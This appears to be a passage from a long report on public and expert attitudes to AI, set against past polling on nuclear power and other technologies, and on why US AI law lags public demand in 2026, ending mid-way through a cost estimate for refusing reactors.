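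Younger people are generally more accepting of AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reports this pattern in Britain, Australia and Serbia. Its evidence on gender is more mixed, since some studies find almost no difference between men and women.

Religion has no consistent effect. Flanders and Nungsari found that people with a more secular outlook were more favourable to AI within one of their profiles and, though the evidence was weaker, less favourable within another. Someone who distrusts inherited authority may welcome AI as progress or reject it as another authority that nobody can question.

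Views on AI also don't follow the usual party pattern in the United States, where Republicans have long favoured nuclear power more than Democrats have. In a 2025 Pew survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. Cultural theory can explain this after the fact, because each side has reasons to dislike AI. Egalitarians can object to the power of a few rich companies, individualists to surveillance, and religious conservatives to machines that take over human roles.

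It is also possible that most Americans have not yet learned which view of AI belongs to their party. Similarly, in the nanotechnology study, Republicans and Democrats who had read only the definition both averaged 2.66. Even so, people who share a worry about AI may disagree about limiting it, since conservatives were less keen on regulation in the survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues.

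## How attitudes have changed over time

A survey from a single year cannot show whether Americans are slowly taking sides on AI or have yet to make up their minds. To measure change, pollsters have to ask the same population the same question at least twice, with the same answer options and preferably by the same method. Comparisons that don't do this can mislead badly. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* found that 61% of Americans favoured the use of nuclear energy in 2025. The next year, Gallup (2026) found that only 45% favoured a nuclear plant in their own area. The second figure was lower because people are less willing to accept a plant nearby than nuclear energy in general, not because support had collapsed.

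Even when pollsters repeat the same question, the results can change for different reasons. After a shock such as an accident, many people may change their minds within days, then change them back as news coverage fades. In drift, people adjust their views over years as prices, politics or news coverage change. Generational replacement shifts the average without anyone changing their mind, because older people die and younger people with other views reach adulthood. A wording effect is a change in results caused by a change in the question rather than in opinion.

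Two polls are rarely enough to separate the effect of an accident from gradual change in attitudes. If one poll comes two years before an accident and the next comes a month after it, the difference between them includes two years of gradual change as well as the effect of the accident.

### Science and technology, 1972 to 1986

In the early 1970s, many commentators thought Americans were turning against science. La Porte and Metlay (1974), in *Technology observed*, argued that people distinguished science from technology and were wary only of technology. They had surveyed 980 adult Californians in 1972. About 86% agreed that many useful inventions would never appear unless scientists could study things with no obvious use, and 75% agreed that discoveries are basically good and only their use causes trouble. But 52% disagreed that controlling which inventions are produced would make life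 worse, while 37% agreed.

The evidence that people wanted technology regulated is weaker than this suggests. Respondents split almost evenly on whether regulation wrongly interferes with the right to buy things. Slightly more agreed than disagreed (47% to 43%) that nobody should regulate inventions because nobody knows how. The survey also had no statement about whether anyone should regulate scientists, so differences in wording may explain part of the distinction between science and technology.

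The same people thought well of technologies they already had. *They watch and wonder* (La Porte and Metlay, 1973) reports that 93% thought household appliances had made life better, as did 73% for cars and even 49% for atomic weapons. Yet over 70% thought people had become too dependent on machines.

For an actual trend, there is a question on control that the National Science Foundation asked in 1972 and 1976. The Office of Technology Assessment's *New Developments in Biotechnology* (1987) repeated it in a survey of 1,273 US adults in autumn 1986:

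| Society's control over science and technology should | 1972 | 1976 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase | 28% | 31% | 43% |
| Stay as it is | 48% | 45% | 46% |
| Decrease | 7% | 10% | 8% |
| Not sure | 17% | 14% | 2% |

The office, which advised Congress, noted that a majority might want more control within a decade if the rise continued. But much of the rise came from the near disappearance of "not sure" answers, perhaps because a different organisation did the interviewing. Among people who gave an opinion, the share wanting more control rose by 10 points, from 34% to 44%, compared with 15 points among all respondents.

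The 1986 survey came six months after the Chernobyl disaster and ten months after the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded. Even so, 62% expected the benefits of innovation to outweigh its risks over the next 20 years, compared with 58% in 1980. Among those who expected one to outweigh the other, the share was about 70% in both years. The two disasters do not seem to have reduced confidence in technology as a whole.

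Most of the survey concerned genetic engineering, which was then hardly used outside the laboratory. About 66% thought it would make life better for everyone, although 52% thought its products were at least somewhat likely to be a serious danger. About 82% approved of small experimental releases of altered organisms, but only 42% would let companies release them on a large scale. People also disliked not knowing the odds. If an altered organism greatly raised farm output, 55% would approve its use despite a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a local species. Only 46% would approve if the risk was "unknown, but very remote", which presumably means less than 1 in 1,000. Later polls on GM food mostly asked other questions, so these figures serve as a baseline but mostly can't be tracked over time.

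### Three Mile Island

Nuclear power has the longest record of repeated polls. Ramana (2011), in *Nuclear power and the public*, gives the results of a CBS News question on building more plants, and Gallup has republished two of its own early series:

| US adults | 1976–77 | 1979 | 1980 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support building more plants (CBS News) | 69% | 46% | – | 34% |
| Against a plant in their area (Gallup) | 45% | 60% | – | 73% |
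| Cut back operations until rules are stricter (Gallup) | 40% | 66% | 55% | 66% |

Opinion had begun to turn against nuclear power before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Ramana writes that support "plummeted" after the accident, but the 23-point fall in the CBS figures took place over two years. In October 1978 the pollster Harris found 56% opposed to a nuclear plant in their community and 35% in favour, a sharp reversal of its earlier results. Resources' *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island* reports that CBS News and the *New York Times* repeated the question shortly after the accident and got almost the same answer. Much of the 15-point rise in Gallup's figure for local opposition therefore probably happened before the accident, although Gallup and Harris worded their questions differently.

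Harris asked many times whether to build more plants, and the answers show the effect of the accident itself more clearly. Supporters led opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident and by 1 point just after it, which would mean that about one person in eight changed sides. By August the lead had recovered to 19 points. It disappeared again in October and November, around the time a presidential commission reported on the accident, and stood at 12 points in January 1980. Nine months after Three Mile Island, supporters had regained a little under half of the lead they had lost, and fresh news about the accident could still reduce support.

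In the week after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, 30% of respondents to a Harris poll said nuclear plants were "not so safe", only 2 points more than in October 1978. As with other near misses, some people concluded that luck had prevented a catastrophe and others that the emergency systems had worked. Support for new plants still fell, so an accident can apparently make people more reluctant to expand a technology without changing their general view of its safety.

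The wording of survey questions affected responses more than the accident did. Resources found that opposition varied by 40 percentage points across twelve questions linking new plants to safety, depending on how much reassurance each question contained. Between 67% and 75% approved of a temporary moratorium until safety questions had been answered, but only 21% to 26% would have objected to new licences if the government insisted on better safety standards. No more than 20% wanted every plant shut permanently.

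The accident's effect abroad varied by country. Resources' *The accident heard around the world* describes large increases in opposition in Canada and Sweden, little change in Japan and West Germany and, if anything, a decrease in France. Even so, 76% of the French thought the accident serious or catastrophic.

### Chernobyl and Fukushima

Chernobyl moved opinion much further. Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2018), in *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe*, collected polls from 1977 to 2016 and calculated an acceptance score for each country and year:

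acceptance = % in favour ÷ (% in favour + % opposed)

A score of 0.5 means an even split among people with an opinion. The table gives the median change from the year before each accident to the year after it.

| Accident | Countries with data | Median change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 11 | −0.11 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 17 | −0.33 |
| Fukushima, 2011 | 32 | −0.17 |

A fall of 0.33 would turn an even split into opposition of about five to one. The three figures are not strictly comparable because they come from different sets of countries. The database also mixes questions about nuclear power in general, new plants and local plants. If pollsters asked a different question after an accident, some of the measured change comes from the wording. Where a country had several polls in a year, the database keeps only the one most favourable to nuclear power.

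Average acceptance of nuclear power across many countries declined until the late 1980s, recovered until about 2010 and then declined again. The recovery from Chernobyl therefore took many years, whereas American opinion began to recover within months of Three Mile Island. American polls don't show exactly when opinion recovered from Chernobyl. Gallup first asked whether people favoured using nuclear energy in 1994, when 57% did. Support for building more plants rose from 34% in a 1986 CBS News poll to 57% in 2008.

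The size of the drop in support for nuclear power after Fukushima depends heavily on the question asked and the time between polls. The CBS figure fell 14 points to 43% in March 2011, but the earlier reading was three years old. SEJ's *Public Support for Nuclear Power Falls Amid Japan Crisis* describes a poll with a shorter gap, in which support for increased use of nuclear power fell from 47% in October 2010 to 39%. Gallup's question about using nuclear energy showed no lasting drop. Frank Newport reported for Gallup in 2012 that 57% were in favour, the same as in early March 2011, a few days before the accident. The shock may have worn off within a year, or it may have affected people's views of new reactors but not existing ones.

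Bauer and colleagues also compared 23 countries with earlier readings from the same countries. They estimated that Fukushima lowered acceptance by about 0.1, whereas the average had moved by less than 0.01 in each of the two previous years. They warn against asking people after the accident what they had thought before it, as other researchers had done, because people then overstate how much their views have changed.

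Swiss opinion of nuclear energy was slow to recover after the Fukushima accident in 2011. On a ten-point scale, Swiss people's worry about radioactive contamination stayed between 4.9 and 5.3 from 2003 to 2010, then rose from 5.1 to 5.7 in 2011. *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima* (Kristiansen, Bonfadelli and Kovic, 2016) reports that Swiss opinion became only slightly more positive across surveys in 2012, 2013 and 2014. But the first survey came a year after the accident, so the surveys would have missed any earlier recovery.

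### The low of 2016 and the recovery since

In Gallup's polls, support for using nuclear energy fell from a peak of 62% in 2010 to 44% in 2016, a bigger drop than most American polls recorded after Fukushima. The 2016 figure was the lowest in the series, though it did not come right after an accident. Gallup thought support fell more because cheap and plentiful oil and gas had made nuclear power seem unnecessary than because people feared accidents.

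If so, higher energy prices should have the opposite effect, and they seem to have done so. Americans were still divided over nuclear power in March 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine and energy prices jumped. By 2023, 55% were in favour, and by 2025, 61%. In Japan, the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* found that support for restarting reactors rose from 38% in February 2022 to 51% a year later, the first majority since Fukushima. Both trends fit the idea that people are more willing to tolerate a feared technology when they need it more. But this explanation came after the fact, and Gallup says only that inflation "may have contributed".

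American support for nuclear power has continued to rise. In March 2026, 46% of Americans wanted more emphasis on producing nuclear power, up from 32% in 2019 and the highest figure Gallup has recorded. 45% favoured a nuclear plant in their own area and 53% opposed one, compared with 40% and 59% in 2007.

Generational replacement might explain part of the slow rise in support for local plants, but not the faster change on emphasis. In 2026, 50% of adults under 35 favoured a local plant, compared with 39% of those aged 55 or over. If new adults replace about 1.5% of the adult population each year and this 11-point gap has been constant, replacement would have raised support by about 3 points over 19 years, more than half of the rise since 2007. On emphasis, younger adults were no more supportive than older ones (40% against 44%), and support rose by 14 points in only seven years, so many people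 must have changed their minds.

Young adults' greater acceptance of nuclear reactors may not last. If people grow warier of reactors as they age, today's young adults will come to resemble their parents, and the average attitude will stay the same. In 1974, when young people were the ones uneasy about technology, La Porte and Metlay wondered whether they would stay uneasy as they aged. Only repeated surveys that follow people born in the same years can settle such questions.

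Pollsters who ask nearly identical questions can also find very different levels of support. Bisconti (2026), an American polling consultancy, asks about using nuclear energy in almost the same words as Gallup. It found about three quarters of Americans in favour in 2026, up from about half in 1983, whereas Gallup's latest figure is 61%. The gap probably comes from how the two firms find and interview people. Both have recently recorded rising support, and this upward trend is more reliable than either firm's percentage.

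### AI from 2015 to autumn 2026

AI has no record like this. The usual starting point is a survey of 2,000 Americans that the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran in June 2018. GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* reports that 41% supported developing AI, 22% opposed it and 28% were neutral. Respondents first read a definition of AI and five examples of its uses, such as translation and diagnosing disease, which may have made AI sound useful. Results from a later poll without that introduction would not be directly comparable.

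*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in September 2026, 64% of 2,140 US adults thought AI was developing too fast, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. These figures don't show a fall from the 41% support for AI recorded in 2018, because someone can support a technology and still want it to arrive more slowly. They also can't be compared with the 25% of Americans who thought science and technology were growing too fast in 1986, because that question was about science and technology in general.

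Most Americans already wanted AI kept in check in 2018, when 82% agreed that AI and robots require careful management. Agreement was so high that it had little room to rise. In the 2026 poll, about 8 in 10 thought the government should give priority to keeping AI under human control.

Better evidence comes from questions that pollsters have repeated word for word. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked whether people are more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. Monmouth University asked in 2015 and January 2023 whether people worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race. YouGov has asked how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race.

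| US adults | Earlier readings | Later readings |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 37% (2021), 38% (2022) | 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025) |
| Worried about a threat to human existence (Monmouth) | 44% (2015) | 55% (2023) |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% (2023) | 43% (2025) |

The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, without any accident. ChatGPT had come out at the end of November 2022, and the following spring prominent researchers publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. Unlike the shock of Three Mile Island, this concern had hardly faded two years later, possibly because AI stayed in the news and in people's working lives.

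Worry about extinction seems to have risen between 2015 and early 2023 and then roughly levelled off. The Sentience Institute, a research group, also found in its AIMS survey that Americans felt more threatened by AI in 2023 than in 2021. In September 2026, 73% of respondents told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. This figure is hard to compare with earlier ones because Quinnipiac asked whether AI *could* threaten survival, which is easier to agree with than YouGov's question about AI causing the end of the human race. Nobody can tell how much of the apparent large rise is real until pollsters repeat one of the older questions.

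Other signs also suggest that opinion has soured since 2025. Quinnipiac, for example, found that views of AI worsened while its use grew. The five surveys that Roser compared do not add to this evidence, because they asked different questions and do not show a change over time. Views on what should be done about AI may have changed less. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

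### Which warnings move people

Trends in opinion rarely show why it changed. Experiments that test messages can help explain this, depending on what they measure. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and human extinction. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time, and so saw every message about three times.

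Messages about jobs did best, then messages about children, and messages about extinction did worst. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and respond most to harms they can picture happening to themselves. They note that Americans hardly searched online for "AI regulation" until August 2025, when news spread of teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

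The researchers conclude that extinction is not an effective theme for engaging the public, but their test cannot show this because it ranks messages against each other without a control group that saw none. If all six themes made people more willing to sign a petition, one of them would still come last. Each theme was also judged on only three messages, and a single unpopular one considerably lowered the average for mental health. According to the abstract, extinction came last in every demographic group, but it came fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds. Several of the researchers work for groups that want to mobilise the public on AI, so they have a practical reason to look for the strongest message but little reason to check whether the weakest one has some effect.

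Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI. But in their own survey of five countries, people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. This would explain why a message about extinction is less effective than one about jobs.

Some critics fear that warnings about AI causing human extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and false information. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried more about immediate harms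 than about catastrophe.

So warnings about extinction can change what people believe, even if other warnings are better at getting them to act. But the experiments tested a few headlines, not years of coverage in which editors must choose what to leave out. If newspapers replaced stories about discrimination with stories about extinction, concern about discrimination might still fall.

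## What policymakers and experts think, and when law follows the public

A change in public opinion affects the law only if lawmakers respond to it. They may judge a technology much as voters do, or they may know more about it, answer to different people and want different things. Surveys of officials and researchers give some idea of which is true for AI.

### What officials think about AI

The best evidence covers local officials in the United States. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and townships in spring 2022 and another 504 in spring 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

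| Agree that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |

The party mix of the samples does not explain the rise, because the 2023 sample was slightly more Republican. Support grew by 25 points among Republicans and by 9 among Democrats, whose support was already higher and had less room to grow. The gap between these increases looks too large to be chance in a simple comparison of the percentages, but it was not statistically significant in the researchers' model, which used the full five-point scale and corrected for the many questions tested.

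Officials wanted more regulation in 2023 even though their expectations of AI's specific effects had not detectably changed. Across both years, 83% expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation and 48% fewer local jobs. Republicans and Democrats mostly agreed about these effects but disagreed about policies, so an official's view of the danger does little to predict which rules she would support. The survey did not ask about mass deaths or loss of control over AI, though 56% thought AI would make a war between great powers more likely.

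Just over half of the officials did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), a YouGov survey of British members of parliament, found that 44% were optimistic about AI but only 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society.

The closest thing to a recent survey of members of the US Congress is *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026), by the consultancy Penta. It reports answers from 2,060 federal policymakers, senior staff and opinion formers, collected between February and April 2026. About 51% put AI among the three areas most in need of more federal regulation, compared with 34% for cryptocurrencies. The figures do not separate members of Congress from other respondents, and respondents who chose AI may still want only mild rules.

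### Where AI researchers agree with the public

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 people who had recently written papers on AI. Some of the questions came from a 2023 survey of the British public.

| | AI researchers, 2024 | UK public, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh or balance the risks | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
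| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | under 1% | 36% |

Both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They differed much more about benefits. A larger share of the public gave no clear answer on the balance of risks and benefits, but excluding those people only narrows the 30-point gap to about 24 points.

The researchers came from 92 countries, though those working in Britain gave similar answers to the rest. Only 7.6% of the people invited took part, and more than three quarters of them worked in universities or research organisations. The answers date from June and July 2024, so they do not reflect what AI systems have done since.

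O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, and called the results a corrective to the attention that existential risk receives. Only about 3% named existential risk, while the largest category, malicious use, had 11%. But the question allowed one answer, so a researcher who thought extinction fairly likely could still have named misuse. The 3% also excludes "alignment and control" (4%) and "disempowerment" (1%), which were separate categories. Adding them would raise the share to as much as 8%.

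Surveys that ask experts for a probability give a different impression. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. The Forecasting Research Institute's experiments showed that percentage estimates of rare disasters are unreliable, but few people who believed that number would call the technology safe.

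Many researchers seem to think AI is both very useful and very dangerous. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a study by Bao and colleagues in which 41% of AI scientists saw high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. They also cite a Pew survey in which AI experts were more optimistic than the public but shared its wish for more regulation. In the survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, the students with master's-level training gave a similar mix of answers.

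### Why experts are more optimistic

Experts may be more optimistic because they know more, because they gain more, or because optimists are more likely to become experts.

The evidence that knowledge makes people less afraid of AI is weak. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least concerned about catastrophe were those who knew least about the main ideas of AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI from causing harm. This suggests that people can be skilled at building AI without knowing much about how it might fail. It does not prove that learning about AI safety makes people worry, since people who already worry have more reason to read about it.

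A financial stake seems to affect researchers' views somewhat. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI. However, 43% of them thought companies should need explicit permission to train AI on people's text and images, a rule that could cost their employers a lot of money. The share among academics was only slightly higher, at 47%.

Selection probably explains much of the gap on benefits, because someone who thinks AI has no good uses is unlikely to spend years studying it. Almost no researchers held that view, compared with 36% of the public.

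Research on nuclear power also suggests that scientists' views of risk vary with their field and employer. In 1993 the political scientists Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith reported that life scientists saw more danger in nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and that scientists at universities saw more than those who worked as business consultants. Since all of them were scientists, expertise in general cannot explain these differences. To separate the effects of training, employment and selection, researchers would have to follow the same people from before they chose a field until after they had worked in it.

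### How often popular policies become law

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. They compared whether the government adopted each change within four years with the views of middle-income people, the views of affluent people and the positions of interest groups. When their model included all three, middle-income people's views had almost no independent effect, while affluent people's views and interest groups' positions had substantial effects. Even when 80% of the public supported a change, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time.

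Christopher Wlezien, who proposed the thermostat theory, and his colleagues Alexander Branham and Stuart Soroka challenged this in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017). They used the same data and found that majorities of middle-income and rich people agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and middle-income people 47%. When two groups agree so often, it is hard to tell from a statistical model whose views mattered.

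Their criticism weakens the claim that the rich decide policy, but not the finding that popular changes often fail. That finding matters more for AI, because people with higher incomes were more likely to want AI regulated in the 2021 survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues. A government that listened only to them would still have had a reason to act.

Popular policies are more likely to become law under five conditions:

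- Salience: enough people would change their vote over the issue.
- Agreement across parties: most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the US Senate, so one party can rarely pass them alone.
- Weak opposition: no well-organised group would lose a lot from the change.
- A ready policy: someone has already drafted a workable rule when attention arrives, as the political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s.
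- An agency: some public body has the staff and powers to enforce the rule.

A large majority may not be enough to win a legislator's support. In a hypothetical district of 100,000 voters, 70,000 want a restriction and 30,000 oppose it. If 1% of the supporters and 5% of the opponents would change their vote over the issue, a legislator who backs the restriction gains at most 700 votes and risks losing 1,500, so siding with the minority is safer for her.

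### The gap between opinion and law on AI

By late 2026, most Americans wanted AI to develop more slowly and the government to keep it under human control. Federal policy rested mainly on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September. According to Reuters, six of the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

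Most binding rules on AI developers come from states. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. Both laws mostly require disclosure and do not slow development, so even the strictest states have not given the public what it says it wants.

AI met few of the five conditions in federal politics. Voters cared about it, but less than about most other issues. Fortune (2026) describes a Blue Rose Research survey in which AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. On election day in November, PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported that about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the top issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, which left at most about 3 in 10 for everything else. Senator Bernie Sanders nevertheless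 said that AI had become a major campaign issue across the country.

Democratic and Republican voters were closer to each other on AI than the two parties' candidates were. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Penta scored candidates in the June primaries from −100 (shut AI down) to +100 (unleash it). Democrats averaged −31 and Republicans +34. Neither party had much to gain by acting alone. In Labow's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

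Several AI policies were ready, but they conflicted. In March, the White House asked Congress for a framework that would override state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’ Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026). In September, a bill from two Republican senators and a Democrat was the only one with a chance before 2027, according to Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026). Policy for an AI slowdown was much less ready. A technology governance expert told Newsweek it was uncertain whether any legal mechanism existed for the federal government to order one (*AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026).

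No federal agency could license AI models either, although *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes strong support in both parties for an AI regulator. GM crops had been easier in this respect, because three existing agencies could take on their regulation in 1986.

In April 2026, only 11% of respondents to Punchbowl News' survey of people in Congress, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass before the next Congress. Two years earlier, 13% of respondents to the same survey thought AI regulation was likely to pass that year, though the question was slightly different.

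### Competing explanations for the gap

Opponents of a slowdown most openly cite competition with China. In NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson says "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" because the United States would lose its edge. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said he would be open to a pause if it were verifiable and included China. This argument can explain why Congress has not slowed AI, but it does not explain well why there is no federal disclosure rule. California already imposes one on the leading American companies, so a similar federal rule would cost them little extra.

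Industry influence is harder to assess because companies want different things. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light regulation, had raised over $100 million and entered nearly 30 races by June. AI-focused funds had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by mid-July, according to WYSU (2026). Some industry money supported the other side, including a group aligned with Anthropic. Candidates who wanted AI safety rules did reasonably well in the June primaries, and Axios notes that the spending made AI more visible to voters.

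Companies lobbied for federal legislation as well as against it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that OpenAI planned to lobby Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. Semafor describes AI firms pressing Congress to deal with the patchwork of state and local laws. Industry influence would therefore better explain a weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws than the absence of a federal law.

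The dispute over state laws may be a large part of why Congress has not acted. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) names it as one of two issues that had stalled action for years, along with how to protect children online. A legislator who wants strict rules has a good reason to vote against a federal bill that would abolish California's. In a survey reported in the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), 57% of congressional aides favoured a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules, though that wording makes the option hard to oppose. Duball (2026) adds that there were disputes within the parties as well as between them, and that by late July the two chambers had only 33 shared working days left in the year.

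The low priority voters give AI regulation probably made all these obstacles worse, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Few Americans choose a candidate because of farm policy, yet 48% of respondents to Punchbowl's April survey thought Congress would pass a farm bill. Farmers are organised and want the law, while the benefits of AI regulation would be spread across the whole public.

Policymakers may also have judged that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, but the surveys offer little evidence that they see this as a reason to have no rules. In 2023, 55% of the local officials expected AI's overall impact by 2100 to be negative and 22% expected it to be positive. Federal policymakers ranked AI first among areas needing more regulation. Still, a legislator who expects large benefits could reasonably support safety tests and oppose a pause, and no survey has asked members of Congress to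 weigh AI's benefits against its risks.

The British public also wanted far stricter AI rules than its government did, according to *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI* (Perrigo, 2025). Britain has no American campaign funds or dispute over state laws, so causes that the two countries share, such as fear of falling behind and the low priority of AI at elections, probably matter too.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and members of both parties are forming a House caucus on AI safety. That may help with drafting a bill and getting it to a vote. Democrats will still need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and either President Trump's signature or two thirds of both houses to override his veto.

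## Five technologies compared: when concern became restriction

Public demand has not yet produced a federal AI law in the United States, but governments and scientists have restricted other dangerous technologies, sometimes within months of an alarm. This section compares five of them: nuclear power, recombinant DNA, the chemicals known as CFCs, solar geoengineering and mirror life. The comparison covers who had already benefited from each technology, what rules existed, who seemed to be in control, what triggered action, who decided, and what they restricted.

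The comparison can test three simple claims. If past benefits protect a technology from restriction, people should rarely give up one that millions use every day. If a technology without beneficiaries is easy to stop, societies should readily restrict one that nobody has used yet. If a technology's dangers alone determine whether it is restricted, similar countries should treat it alike.

### Nuclear power in four countries

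In March 1974, after the price of oil had roughly quadrupled, French Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced a plan to generate most of the country's electricity from nuclear power, which then supplied little of it. Neither the public nor parliament debated the plan first, according to Jeffrey Heninger's case study *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023). The state-owned utility EDF built the plants, and by 1986 they supplied about 70% of French electricity.

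Past benefits may explain why France kept its reactors after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, though they can't explain why it first chose them. Closing them would have meant replacing most of the country's electricity supply. Italy got only about 5% of its electricity from reactors at the time, so it could give them up much more easily.

Italians never voted directly on closing their nuclear plants. The 1987 referendum asked whether the central government could choose a site over a local council's objections, whether councils that accepted a plant should receive payments, and whether the state utility could join nuclear projects abroad. The anti-nuclear side won 70–80% of the vote on each question. Governments treated the results as a rejection of nuclear power as a whole, and the last two plants closed in 1990, according to World Nuclear News' *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear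 power* (2026).

The Italian government elected in 2008 planned new reactors. In a referendum in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident, 94% of voters rejected them. That figure overstates the opposition, because this kind of referendum is valid only if more than half the electorate takes part, so supporters of nuclear power had a reason to stay at home. Turnout was about 55%, so just over half of all eligible voters rejected the plan.

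Italy's parliament cleared the way for a return to nuclear power in 2026 without consulting voters. The lower house passed the bill by 155 votes to 86 and the Senate by 81 to 51. Zampano reports that the government cited climate targets, rising electricity demand and the energy risks exposed by Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Opponents could still force a third referendum by collecting 500,000 signatures.

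Germany fits less well with the idea that past benefits protect a technology. Reactors supplied about 22% of its electricity in 2010 and had supplied at least that share for decades. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had passed a law to phase them out slowly, and Angela Merkel's government delayed the phase-out in late 2010. After Fukushima, Merkel shut the oldest reactors within days, and in June 2011 parliament voted to close the rest by 2022. The last three closed in April 2023.

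The French saw the Fukushima accident on television too, and kept their reactors. Germany already had a phase-out plan to return to, a Green party in parliament, and a movement that had been fighting reactors since local people opposed a plant at Wyhl in the 1970s. It also had an important state election two weeks after the accident, which put a Green in charge of a state for the first time.

Nuclear plants became too expensive to build in the United States, though the country never decided to abandon nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept adding safety requirements, some while plants were under construction. In 1973 the government's Atomic Energy Commission projected that reactors would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. Heninger (2023) notes in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that their share has been about 20% since the late 1980s.

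Institutions help explain why nuclear power fared differently in France and Italy. A few ministers and state engineers could commit France to reactors, and protesters had few ways to stop them, whereas Italy's constitution let voters strike down a law. Differences between the reactors cannot explain the outcomes, because EDF based its main reactors on a design by the American firm Westinghouse, which had also supplied Italy's plant at Trino.

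Policy has since moved back towards reactors in most of the four countries. President Macron announced six new reactors in 2022, and a year later the French parliament repealed a target of cutting nuclear power's share of electricity to half. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the American regulator to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. Friedrich Merz, Germany's chancellor since 2025, has called the phase-out a mistake, but operators are dismantling the closed plants.

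### What it cost to refuse reactors

AI Impacts argues that countries that turned away from nuclear power lost billions of dollars and up to tens of thousands of lives a year. If that is right, fear of a technology can outweigh a very large benefit, but some of the figures are not well supported.

For the United States, Heninger assumes that under better regulation nuclear electricity would cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal, and that it would replace a fifth of the country's supply of about 4 billion megawatt-hours:

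20% × 4 billion × $20 = $16 billion a year

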